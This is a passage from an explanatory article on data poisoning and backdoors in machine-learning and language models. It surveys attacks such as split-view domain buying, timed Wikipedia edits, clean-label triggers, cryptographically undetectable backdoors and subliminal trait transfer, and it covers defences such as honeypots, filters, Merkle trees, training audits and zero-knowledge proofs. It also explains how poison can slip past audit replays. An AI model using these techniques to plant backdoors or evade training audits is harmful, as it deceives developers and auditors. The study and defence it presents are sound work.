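One of the six attacks, ProAttack, was designed as a clean-label attack and uses a prompt as its trigger. On film reviews, P2P reduced ProAttack's success rate from nearly 100 percent to 0.3 percent on Qwen and 9.5 percent on Llama. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one attack on fine-tuned models. Zhao and colleagues didn't test backdoors planted in pretraining, and they acknowledge that adding the prompt to every input limits where the method can be used. The examples that receive the defensive prompt may already be poisoned.

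Neither method shows whether the dataset contains poison. A developer could look for signs of it by running each input with and without the defensive trigger. If the model classifies a stickered sign as "speed limit 50" without the border and as "stop" with it, the disagreement is a reason to inspect that photograph. This would detect an attack only when someone triggered it, and ordinary errors would cause disagreements too.

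### A honeypot for triggers

A third design diverts the backdoor into a harmless component. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) attached a small extra classifier, called a honeypot, to the first layer of a language model. The early layers mostly represent words and phrases, and the later ones represent meaning. It is therefore easy to recognise an odd trigger word from the first layer, but harder to tell whether a film review is favourable.

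The honeypot's loss function makes it concentrate on easy examples. Training multiplies the usual adjustment for each example by √*p*, where *p* is the probability the honeypot gives to the example's label. The factor is 0.9 when *p* is 0.81 and 0.2 when *p* is 0.04. The honeypot therefore soon fits the poisoned examples and learns little about the reviews.

The main classifier then uses the honeypot's results to decide which examples to learn from. For each example *x*, training computes

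*W*(*x*) = honeypot's loss on *x* / main classifier's recent average loss on *x*

and ignores the example if *W* is below 0.1. Suppose the main classifier's loss is 0.7 on two reviews. If the honeypot's loss is 0.02 on the first, *W* is about 0.03 and the main classifier skips it. If the honeypot's loss on the second is 0.65, *W* is about 0.93 and the review stays. As the main classifier gets better at clean reviews, their *W* rises further, which widens the gap. After training, the developer throws the honeypot away.

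Tang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, at a poison rate of 5 percent. Without a defence, all four backdoors worked every time. With the honeypot, a trigger word worked 7 percent of the time and a trigger sentence 8 percent. Two subtler triggers, a biblical writing style and an unusual sentence structure, still worked 21 and 23 percent of the time. With the best of the five other defences, those two worked around 60 percent of the time. The honeypot lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by about one or two percentage points.

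Tang and colleagues also tried attacks designed to make the poison harder for the honeypot to learn, including one with the lowest poison rate that still produced a working backdoor. None succeeded more than 25 percent of the time. But the cut-off for *W* must be chosen carefully, because the trigger word worked 35 percent of the time at 0.05, and accuracy fell to 84 percent at 0.4.

None of the tests included a clean-label attack. The honeypot should work if the trigger is a conspicuous word, whatever the labels are. It would probably do worse if the poison resembled ordinary members of its class, because the first layer would then contain nothing that made the poison unusually easy to learn. A developer could also use the ignored examples as a list of possible poison, although Tang and colleagues use them only to protect the model.

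### Planting poison to test a filter

Developers who rely on a filter need to know how much poison it would miss in their own data, and published results are at best a rough guide. In Qi and colleagues' tests, SPECTRE found all the poison from one attack on CIFAR-10 but none from the same attack on road signs.

A developer can measure a filter's recall, the share of poison it finds, by planting known poison. They make 50 poisoned photographs, record which ones they are, mix them into the dataset and run the filter. If it finds 45, its measured recall is 90 percent, but with only 50 planted items the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent. The developer then removes all 50, including any the filter missed, before training the final model.

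That figure holds only for poison similar to what the developer planted. Activation clustering found every poisoned CIFAR-10 picture from BadNets, the patch attack by Gu and colleagues, but none from another attack that also used wrong labels. A developer who had planted only BadNets pictures would have measured a recall of 100 percent and missed the other attack. It is safer to plant several kinds of poison and report the recall for each, because an average would hide the kind the detector misses.

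The number of planted items can also distort the result. Fifty similar pictures make up 1 percent of a class of 5,000, but an attacker might use only 10, or 0.2 percent. Under the condition for spectral signatures given earlier, the smaller group would need to be 2.2 times as far from the clean pictures to meet the same guarantee. The developer should plant about as many items as a real attacker would need, in separate runs if necessary.

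Poisoned pictures from one attack tend to escape a filter together, which can make a test with planted pictures misleading. Suppose the filter finds 45 of the 50 planted pictures and no other poison. A developer who assumes that each similar poisoned picture has an independent 10 percent chance of escaping would put the chance of three all escaping at 1 in 1,000, and might conclude that there are hardly any in the data. But in three runs against one attack, activation clustering found 66 percent of the poison on average, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. Two nearly perfect runs and one complete failure would give those figures. Repeating the test with new planted pictures and a newly trained model would show whether the filter sometimes fails like this.

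### If a mark can hide, can poison?

The pictures that Bouaziz and colleagues altered to make data taggants passed several poison filters and still changed what models learned. It's reasonable to infer that hidden poison would pass those filters too, because a filter that examines only the altered pictures can't easily detect whether their hidden target is random noise or a photograph of a stop sign.

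The watermark's success is weaker evidence that an attack would work. Bouaziz and colleagues point out that their method changes a model's answers to random patterns, whereas an attack has to change its answers to real inputs. No clean example contradicts the secret label of a noise picture, but a stop sign resembles thousands of correctly labelled ones, so an attacker may need more poison or larger changes, which a filter might catch. The owner's test also accepts the secret label anywhere in the model's top ten answers, while an attacker usually needs the chosen label to come first.

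Whether a mark is hidden also depends on who looks for it and how. When Zhu and colleagues tested their marked pictures with a random key, detection was close to chance. But if all 50,000 pictures in a dataset had the same mark, anyone could reveal it without a key by averaging them. If each pixel value has a standard deviation of about 0.25 across the dataset, the average has a random error of only about 0.001, while the mark shifts it by 0.063. The marked positions would stand out as speckles in an otherwise smooth picture. Similarly, most poisoned pictures made by gradient matching got past Deep k-NN but not past SAGE.

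Tests on actual poison are better evidence than the comparison with marks, and the Wicked Oddities backdoors survived activation clustering almost unweakened.

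## What can hashes, signatures and training records prove?

Hashes and signatures can prove that a dataset hasn't changed since somebody recorded it, which can protect against tampering after release. Training records can provide evidence of which data a model learned from. None of these methods proves that the data were clean when first recorded, so they don't stop an attacker who poisoned the data before then.

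### Buying part of a dataset

Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures is expensive and copyright may forbid sharing them. Each developer downloads whatever the websites serve that day, which may differ from what the dataset's publisher saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies how easily an attacker could exploit this difference by buying expired domains, an attack it calls split-view poisoning.

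"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" examined ten datasets and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01 percent of each for $60 a year or less by buying expired domains that had hosted the pictures. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million pictures, that is about 40,000 pictures. Older lists were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05 percent of LAION-400M, from 2021, and 0.61 percent of FaceScrub, a collection of faces from 2014. The same amount would have bought control of 0.1 percent of COYO-700M on the day it came out, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already lapsed.

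The attack only affects people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the domain. To find out whether people were still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, logged the requests, and answered each with an error message instead of a picture. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The attacker can't change the captions, which are in the publisher's list, but can buy pictures whose captions already name the desired class. The researchers simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset. A model trained on this altered copy gave the attacker's label to the chosen target picture 60 percent of the time.

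They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none. In one older dataset, only one domain had both a new owner and changed pictures, but the owner was a speculator who returned an advertisement for every request.

### Timing an edit

An attacker can poison training data taken from Wikipedia without buying anything. Developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which its operators made on the 1st and 20th of each month when Carlini and colleagues studied them. The copying program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before the article is copied stays in the snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

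The attacker has to edit an article before the program copies it, but late enough that nobody reverts the edit first. About 32 percent of reversions took more than an hour. By combining these times for every article, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia, the figure mentioned earlier. The share was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they studied, and reached 25 percent in one of them. Limits on how fast one person can edit would make such large shares unrealistic, but an attacker would need far less.

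Hashing the snapshot doesn't help, because the malicious edit is already in it. The researchers suggest copying articles in random order instead. If copying took 24 hours and volunteers took 2.5 hours to remove a bad edit, an edit made at a random moment would get into the snapshot only about a tenth of the time. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply its trusted moderators' corrections before release. The researchers estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the problem, but the researchers don't report any change to the snapshots.

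### The price of checking hashes

Publishing a hash with each address stops split-view poisoning, as long as the developer's download program discards every picture that doesn't match. But the program also discards pictures that websites have changed for innocent reasons, and such changes are very common. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, which had 3.3 million pictures in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62 percent of the pictures still available. The researchers had found no example of the attack this check would prevent.

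Perceptual hashes are meant to stay the same after small changes, so using them would keep most of these pictures. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture to have the same perceptual hash as the original, so these hashes offer little protection against poisoning.

The researchers warned the publishers, and six of the ten datasets now come with image hashes: two versions of Conceptual Captions and four LAION collections. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the download requests they logged. But three more datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

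Publishing hashes helps only if people check them. Two old face datasets had included hashes for years, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts could verify them.

### One hash for a whole dataset

With a Merkle tree, the publisher of the 100,000 road-sign photographs can publish one hash for the whole dataset instead of one per photograph. The publisher hashes each photograph, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, is left.

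In a toy version with four photographs, the hash of two numbers *a* and *b* is the remainder after dividing 10*a* + 3*b* by 97. The files for photographs A, B, C and D have the hashes 12, 45, 78 and 33. A and B have label 1, for "stop", and C and D have label 2, for "speed limit 50". The publisher hashes each file's hash together with its label. For A, 10 × 12 + 3 × 1 = 123, which leaves a remainder of 26. The last column shows what happens if an attacker changes B's label to 2.

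| Hash | Original | After changing B's label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 26 |
| B | 65 | 68 |
| C | 10 | 10 |
| D | 45 | 45 |
| A and B together | 67 | 76 |
| C and D together | 41 | 41 |
| Root | 17 | 10 |

The picture file is the same, but the root has changed from 17 to 10. Anyone who rebuilds the tree and compares its root with the published one will notice the difference. With this toy formula, an attacker could easily find another change that brings the root back to 17. Real systems use a hash such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result.

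The tree also lets a developer check one item quickly. To confirm that B belongs to the dataset, a developer needs only B, the hash of A and the combined hash of C and D. In a dataset of 100,000 photographs, 17 hashes are enough to check one.

An attacker who can replace the photographs on the publisher's website can probably replace the root next to them too. The publisher therefore signs the root with a private key, and developers check the signature with the matching public key. This works as long as the publisher keeps the private key safe and developers get the public key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

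### A signed pipeline for vehicle sounds

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025), by a partner at the venture-capital firm Hack VC, applies these tools to a classifier that recognises vehicles by sound. The dataset contains about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Before training, one file assigns labels to the recordings, a program turns each recording into a spectrogram (a picture of its frequencies over time), and another file divides them into training and test sets. Anyone who can change any of these files can poison the classifier.

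In one test, Dahme changed the labels of 48 truck recordings, 0.5 percent of the dataset, to "car". The classifier then labelled 95.7 percent of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 percent. Dahme points out that trucks make up less than 3 percent of the data, so getting every truck wrong would lower overall accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

The numbers should be read with some caution. About 84 percent of the recordings are cars, so a classifier that always answered "car" would be nearly as accurate. If the poisoned classifier labeled almost every truck a car and overall accuracy didn't change, either the clean classifier already got most trucks wrong or the poisoned one did better on other vehicles. Another test supposedly changed the labels of 192 trucks, but the training set had only about 182.

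The proposed defence doesn't depend on these results. After making the spectrograms, the publisher builds a Merkle tree in which each item's hash is

SHA-256(identifier, label, hash of the recording, hash of the spectrogram)

Each stage of the pipeline signs its output before the next stage uses it, and the training program recomputes the root hash and stops if it doesn't match. Dahme recommends a type of signature that should withstand future quantum computers, because a forged record could still cause harm a decade later.

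This would catch someone who edits the label file after the publisher has built the tree. But Dahme also wants to defend against a dishonest labelling company, which would change the 48 labels before the tree is built. The tree would then include the wrong labels, and every later check would pass. Measuring accuracy separately for each kind of vehicle would be more useful, and Dahme lists it as a way to catch changed labels, though not backdoors.

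### Labels of origin and official rules

A signature can also be attached to a single picture. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for content credentials. These are signed notes attached to a media file that can record which device or program made it and how people edited it. The road-sign publisher could accept only pictures with credentials from cameras it trusts. But many websites strip credentials from uploads, so a missing credential is poor evidence of tampering. A poisoner can also sign their own picture, and the credential will correctly identify the software they used without showing that the changes were malicious.

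Dataset documentation, such as a data card, describes in ordinary language where the data came from, who labelled them and what they are suitable for, but it is often incomplete. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative that found problems with licences and attribution across widely used datasets. If a publisher never recorded where the data came from, signing the dataset doesn't supply that information.

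Governments have started to recommend keeping such records. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published non-binding guidance on securing AI data. It recommends tracking where data come from, verifying hashes and signing changes, and it discusses split-view and frontrunning poisoning.

The EU's AI Act creates legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 10 covers data governance, including where the data came from and how developers label and clean them. Article 15 requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning where appropriate. Neither article prescribes a particular technique. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing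 them, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so the date in force may have changed.

### Were the declared data the data used?

A developer could publish a signed, clean dataset and train on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways for an outside auditor to catch this, called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the auditor the data, the training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the auditor uses tests that need less.

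The most direct test repeats one segment of training. The auditor starts from checkpoint *W*ᵢ₋₁, trains on the data declared for that segment and gets parameters *Ŵ*ᵢ. The error is

‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ / average of ‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ and ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖

If two runs each moved the parameters a distance of 10 and their final parameters are 0.5 apart, the error is 0.5/10, or 0.05. Even an honest developer's error isn't zero, because hardware introduces small random differences, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance.

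Another test uses the fact that a model fits a training example best just after training on it. For each sampled example, the auditor subtracts the model's loss on that example from its average loss on held-out data. This difference should jump at the checkpoint right after the segment in which the developer claims to have used the example. If the developer invented the checkpoint, there is no jump.

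The developer must also derive the starting parameters and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one bit of one example would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't finish training and then construct a false dataset to fit the checkpoints. Checking the order and the jumps on 1 percent of the examples takes about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training, not counting any segments the auditor repeats.

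The main weakness is undeclared extra data. An auditor can't test whether a model has recently learned an example without knowing the example. Repeating a segment of the training can help. In tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, this exposed a developer who had secretly added computer code amounting to 5 percent of a segment's data. But each segment had about 490 million tokens, so adding all 250 of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents to one segment would increase its data by less than 0.1 percent. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the training data in advance.

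### Recording every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, introduce a system that records every update to the parameters instead of relying on occasional checkpoints. A recording program runs alongside the training program and works as follows:

1. The developer commits to the training code and the starting parameters by recording their hashes. The record also includes a number that is valid for only one attempt, so the developer can't keep restarting until the random checks happen to miss a cheat.
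2. Before each update, the recorder stores short fingerprints of the parameters, the optimiser's state (running averages that help set the size of each adjustment) and the batch of data.
3. After the update, it stores fingerprints of the new parameters and the new state.
4. It computes a random number from the record so far. In 1 percent of cases, this number triggers a replay, in which the recorder restores the earlier state, runs the declared code on the declared batch and compares the results.
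5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, so deleting or changing a record breaks the chain.

The order matters. The developer has to commit to the result of an update before finding out whether the recorder will replay it.

Storing all the parameters after every update would be far too slow, so the recorder multiplies each row of each parameter matrix by a fixed, smaller matrix and hashes the result, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. For example, if a row has four parameters, (2, 4, 1, 3), multiplying each by ½ and adding the results gives a sketch of 5. Changing any one parameter changes the sketch. To keep it at 5, a cheat would have to change at least two, such as by raising one and lowering another by the same amount. In general, if the sketch has *l* numbers for each row, a hidden change has to alter at least *l*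 + 1 parameters in that row.

The proof is weaker than it may sound, because a replay compares only the sketches, the optimiser's state and one randomly chosen parameter. If a hidden change touched only 22 of 2 billion parameters, the random choice would hit one of them about once in 90 million replays. Liu and Sharma therefore tried to fool the sketch on a model with 100 million parameters. They trained the model to answer differently on chosen texts, using only changes that the sketch should in theory miss. The sketch still detected every altered model they plotted, although a better attack might exist.

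The replays catch data that the developer didn't declare, because running the declared batch then gives different parameters. If the developer cheats on *k* updates and a replay always exposes a cheat, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99*ᵏ*

That is 92 percent for 250 updates with one undeclared document each. Liu and Sharma also spread the attacks evenly over training in their tests, and the system detected nearly all the attacks large enough to work.

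But a dishonest developer can concentrate the poison in a few updates. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Pythia with about four batches that contained only poisoned data. With four bad updates, the chance of detection is only 4 percent. Raising it to 95 percent would mean replaying more than half of all updates, which would take much more compute.

A valid record lets an auditor check whether a particular text was in the training data. The recorder stores a hash of every short window of tokens in a batch, and the auditor computes the same hashes for that text. If they appear in the record, the text was included. If they don't, and the record is complete, the developer didn't train on that exact text. Choi and colleagues' tests can't show that a text was absent. However, rewording the text changes its hashes, so the auditor needs the exact wording of the poison.

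On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, recording increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. The setting was favourable because the model was split across two processors, and the recorder could do much of its work while they exchanged data. Liu and Sharma didn't test larger models.

The system also relies on some strong assumptions. The recorder runs on the developer's own machine, where the developer controls nearly everything. Liu and Sharma protect its secret keys by scrambling the program that contains them, and assume that the developer can't copy, change or imitate that program. Professionals who break software protection might well be able to. The formal proof assumes a cryptographically secure link to the recorder, which would be slower. The system takes the starting parameters as given, so a developer who fine-tunes a model that already has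 a backdoor can produce a valid record.

### Proof without trusting the developer's machine

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation followed declared rules without revealing the private data or parameters involved. The developer commits to the data and parameters, translates the computation into a large set of equations, and proves that the committed values satisfy them. Checking is fast because the proof reduces large claims to small random tests. For example, a claim about the sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds to check, and a developer who cheats will almost certainly fail.

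Producing the proof takes the most resources. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the resource requirements that different researchers report. The table shows some of these figures alongside the two methods above. The hardware and models differ, so the comparison is only rough.

| Method | What it checks | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | Declared data against saved checkpoints | 1.3% of the training computation, plus any repeated segments |
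| Training Witnesses | A record of every update, with 1% replayed | Up to 19% more training time |
| VeriLoRA, a zero-knowledge proof | Every step of fine-tuning a small adapter on a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds per step, about 1,000 times the step itself |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, a zero-knowledge proof | Every step of fine-tuning a small adapter, and rules about data sources | 17 to 31 seconds per step |

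At VeriLoRA's speed, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks, while the training itself would take less than an hour. Both proof systems in the table cover only the training of a small adapter, with the rest of the model fixed. Proving a full training run is harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image network that is tiny by current standards.

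These proofs can be tied to a particular dataset. In Akgül and colleagues' system, the developer commits to a Merkle tree of the data, their sources and their licences before training. The proof then shows that every batch came from that tree and that the developer kept to declared limits on each source. Because the proof covers every training step, it rules out the four undeclared batches that could go undetected in Training Witnesses.

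Some systems need less computation but prove less. Liang and colleagues prove how well the finished model does on texts that an auditor picks after the developer has committed to the parameters, but not how the model was trained. Proving the parts of the model they implemented takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with about a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The developer can't tailor the model to the test, but an auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger won't include it in the texts. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a model's answers to a dataset signed by an authority, such as a hospital, and reports producing a proof in under a second. It also avoids proving each training step, so it is hard to see how the method could rule out a few hundred extra examples.

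Developers can also train a model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that signs a statement about the code it ran. Xia and colleagues note that this is fast, but the auditor has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the protected area.

### A faithful record of poisoned data

Even a complete zero-knowledge proof of training doesn't help if the data was poisoned before anyone made a record of it. If a publisher unknowingly signs a dataset containing 250 poisoned documents, an honest developer's proof guarantees only that the developer trained the model on that dataset exactly as supplied, including the poisoned documents.

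The records become more useful once somebody has found a poisoned example. Suppose investigators trace one bad road-sign photograph to a contributor who supplied 300 of the 100,000 photographs. The developer can remove all 300 and lose only 0.3 percent of the data. This removes any other poison from that contributor, including clean-label photographs that no filter would have flagged. Without a record of who supplied what, the developer would have to find each poisoned photograph separately.

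Signed versions of the dataset show when the contributor's pictures first appeared, and training records show which models used them. If the developer recorded every update and kept enough checkpoints, they could resume training from the last checkpoint before the poison instead of starting again. An outside auditor may also be able to check whether other companies' models are affected. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model, proves that the model was trained on the dataset, and can later answer an auditor's questions about them with further proofs. The auditor could ask whether the dataset contains a known poisoned document without seeing the rest of the dataset.

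An attacker can make the list of sources less useful by spreading the poisoned data over many accounts or websites, so that removing one source leaves most of the poison in place. The list can also lead investigators to the wrong person. After a split-view attack, it would contain the address of a website whose original owner had let the domain expire, so investigators would need to find out who owned the domain on the day of the download.

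## Is there a limit in principle to detecting poisoned data?

If a defender knows nothing about how clean data should look or how the attack works, no filter can reliably find poisoned examples, because a trigger can be an ordinary feature of the data. Training data can also pass on a trait when no single example looks suspicious. Defenders can still limit the damage without finding the poisoned examples. If they train many models on separate parts of the data and combine the models' answers by vote, they can guarantee that a small number of poisoned examples doesn't change a given answer.

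### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

Filters such as spectral signatures borrow from robust statistics, which assumes that most of the data follow a known pattern. If people's heights form a bell curve around 170 centimetres, a group of entries at 300 centimetres stands out. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody has a comparable description of photographs. They argue that without one, a defender can't distinguish a trigger from a feature that was already in the data.

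To demonstrate this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels alone. When they then added a hat to a picture of something else, the trained classifier was more likely to label it a cat. A cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, and a filter that removed every unusual but plausible picture would remove a lot of clean data.

An attacker may not need to change the dataset. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers can similarly make a CIFAR-10 classifier predict "deer". Both objects work like triggers, but the training data contains no poisoned examples to detect.

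This argument relies on examples and isn't a proof, and it applies to a defender who has only the dataset. A developer with a trusted collection of cat photographs could compare how often hats appear, and one with provenance records might notice that all the hats came from one contributor. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Activation clustering assumes that poisoned and clean representations separate. Some searches for triggers assume the trigger is small, which a hat isn't. Other defences assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, and clean-label attacks can violate that.

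### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues chose an assumption that is tied to the attack's success, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of a picture, such as having a sticker. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on pictures with the feature when exactly *k* other pictures with it were in the training set. The feature's strength is

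*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

or the difference that one more example makes. Suppose a classifier gives stickered stop signs a 2 percent probability of being "speed limit 50" if it trained on no stickered signs, and 92 percent if it trained on 100 poisoned ones. Each poisoned photograph added 0.9 percentage points on average, so the strength must be at least that high somewhere along the way. One more photograph with grass in the background would change almost nothing.

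They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's feature first. This is a reasonable way to define the problem, but it doesn't help a developer whose data contain a natural feature stronger than the attacker's trigger.

To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they trained 100,000 classifiers for each experiment, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They used the results to estimate how much including each picture in training raises the model's output on every other picture. Poisoned pictures raise each other's outputs because they share the trigger, so the detector searches for a group of pictures that raise each other's outputs much more than the rest of the data does. Finding the best group would take too long, so the search starts from a random group, swaps pictures while this improves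 the total, and repeats 1,000 times for each group size. The developer then removes the pictures that appear most often in the resulting groups, usually a tenth of the dataset.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight poisoned datasets, four with wrong labels and four with correct ones. In one of the wrong-label tests, adding the trigger to test pictures cut accuracy from 86.6 to 19.9 percent. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger was 19.7 percent after activation clustering, 31 percent after spectral signatures and 85.1 percent after the new detector. With the new detector, accuracy on pictures with the trigger was within one percentage point of accuracy on pictures without it in all eight tests. The detector also removed a lot of clean data, which lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

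The assumption failed in one of the eight tests, where 5 percent of the data was poisoned. A random half of the dataset contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures, and adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30 percent of the dataset instead of 50 percent fixed the problem. But the researchers noticed the problem by checking their measurements against the list of poisoned pictures, a list that a real developer doesn't have.

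A faint or natural-looking trigger could also violate the assumption if something else in the data is stronger. Targeted attacks don't fit it at all, because they have no trigger, and poisoned pictures made by gradient matching don't need to reinforce each other. Khaddaj and colleagues didn't test these attacks.

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Cryptography sets a stricter limit on detection, but the result assumes a more powerful attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell customers a way to get any loan approved by changing a few digits of their application.

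One construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works for any classifier. The company adds a digital signature check to the model, which treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. A valid signature, which only the company can produce, overrides the normal answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, so testing the model's answers can't feasibly reveal the backdoor. An expert who reads the parameters might still notice the signature check, but wouldn't be able to activate it.

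Another construction hides the backdoor from a defender who has all the parameters and training data. It applies to a simple network with a hidden layer of random numbers that training never adjusts. The company draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern, and adding the secret to any input flips the answer. To tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, a defender would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The company can use exactly the algorithm and data that the bank specified, so inspecting the dataset would not reveal the backdoor.

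In both constructions the attacker controls training. Somebody who can only post pictures on the web can't choose the developer's random numbers or insert a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because filters like spectral signatures exist. They also leave open whether the hidden backdoor would survive if the developer then trained every layer. The proofs therefore matter most to someone who buys a model. An auditor could partly address this by dictating the random numbers, much as Choi and colleagues require developers to derive the starting parameters from a hash of the dataset.

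Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't achieve this kind of secrecy. To plant a rule for which inputs set off the backdoor, the attacker labels examples according to the rule, and the model has to learn it from them. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

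Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy secret rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other sequences with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. Under a hard rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both the attacker's and the defender's models memorised most of their training examples but did no better than chance on new sequences.

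The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies only when the defender already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, so it doesn't show that anyone would discover the backdoor. It also excludes attacks that optimise the poisoned inputs themselves, such as gradient matching and Narcissus.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait of its teacher from outputs unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

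Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and kept 10,000 answers that contained only numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these answers, without the instruction about the animal, and asked it in 50 different ways for its favourite animal. When the teacher's animal was the wolf, the share of answers naming it rose from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent with the model's standard opening instruction, which tells it its name and maker. With a different opening instruction, used in both training and testing, the share reached 97.9 percent. Cloud and colleagues found that harmful behaviour can also spread this way.

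They also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect when teacher and student start from the same parameters. Suppose that giving the teacher its trait moved its parameters by a small amount *d*. Its outputs on the number task then change by about *Jd*, where *J* records how fast each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters move by

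η*J*ᵀ*Jd*

where η is the step size. The dot product of the student's move and the teacher's is

*d* · (η*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = η‖*Jd*‖²

which can't be negative. Unless the trait leaves the outputs completely unchanged, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about.

For example, a model might have two parameters, *a* and *b*, and output *a* + 2*b* on the number task. If the trait raises the teacher's *a* by 0.3 and its *b* by 0.1, the teacher's output rises by 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the student raises *a* by 0.05 and *b* by 0.1 to copy it. The proportions differ from the teacher's, but both parameters still increase, and the dot product of the two changes is 0.025. If the teacher got its trait from one small training step, the student's step also makes the trait slightly stronger.

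*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local result, because it covers the student's first step but doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a whole training run. Their teacher learned to read handwritten digits and had three extra outputs that played no part in this. The student started from the same parameters and learned only to copy the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then read digits with an average accuracy of 55 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing, although it had not been trained on any digit images or labels.

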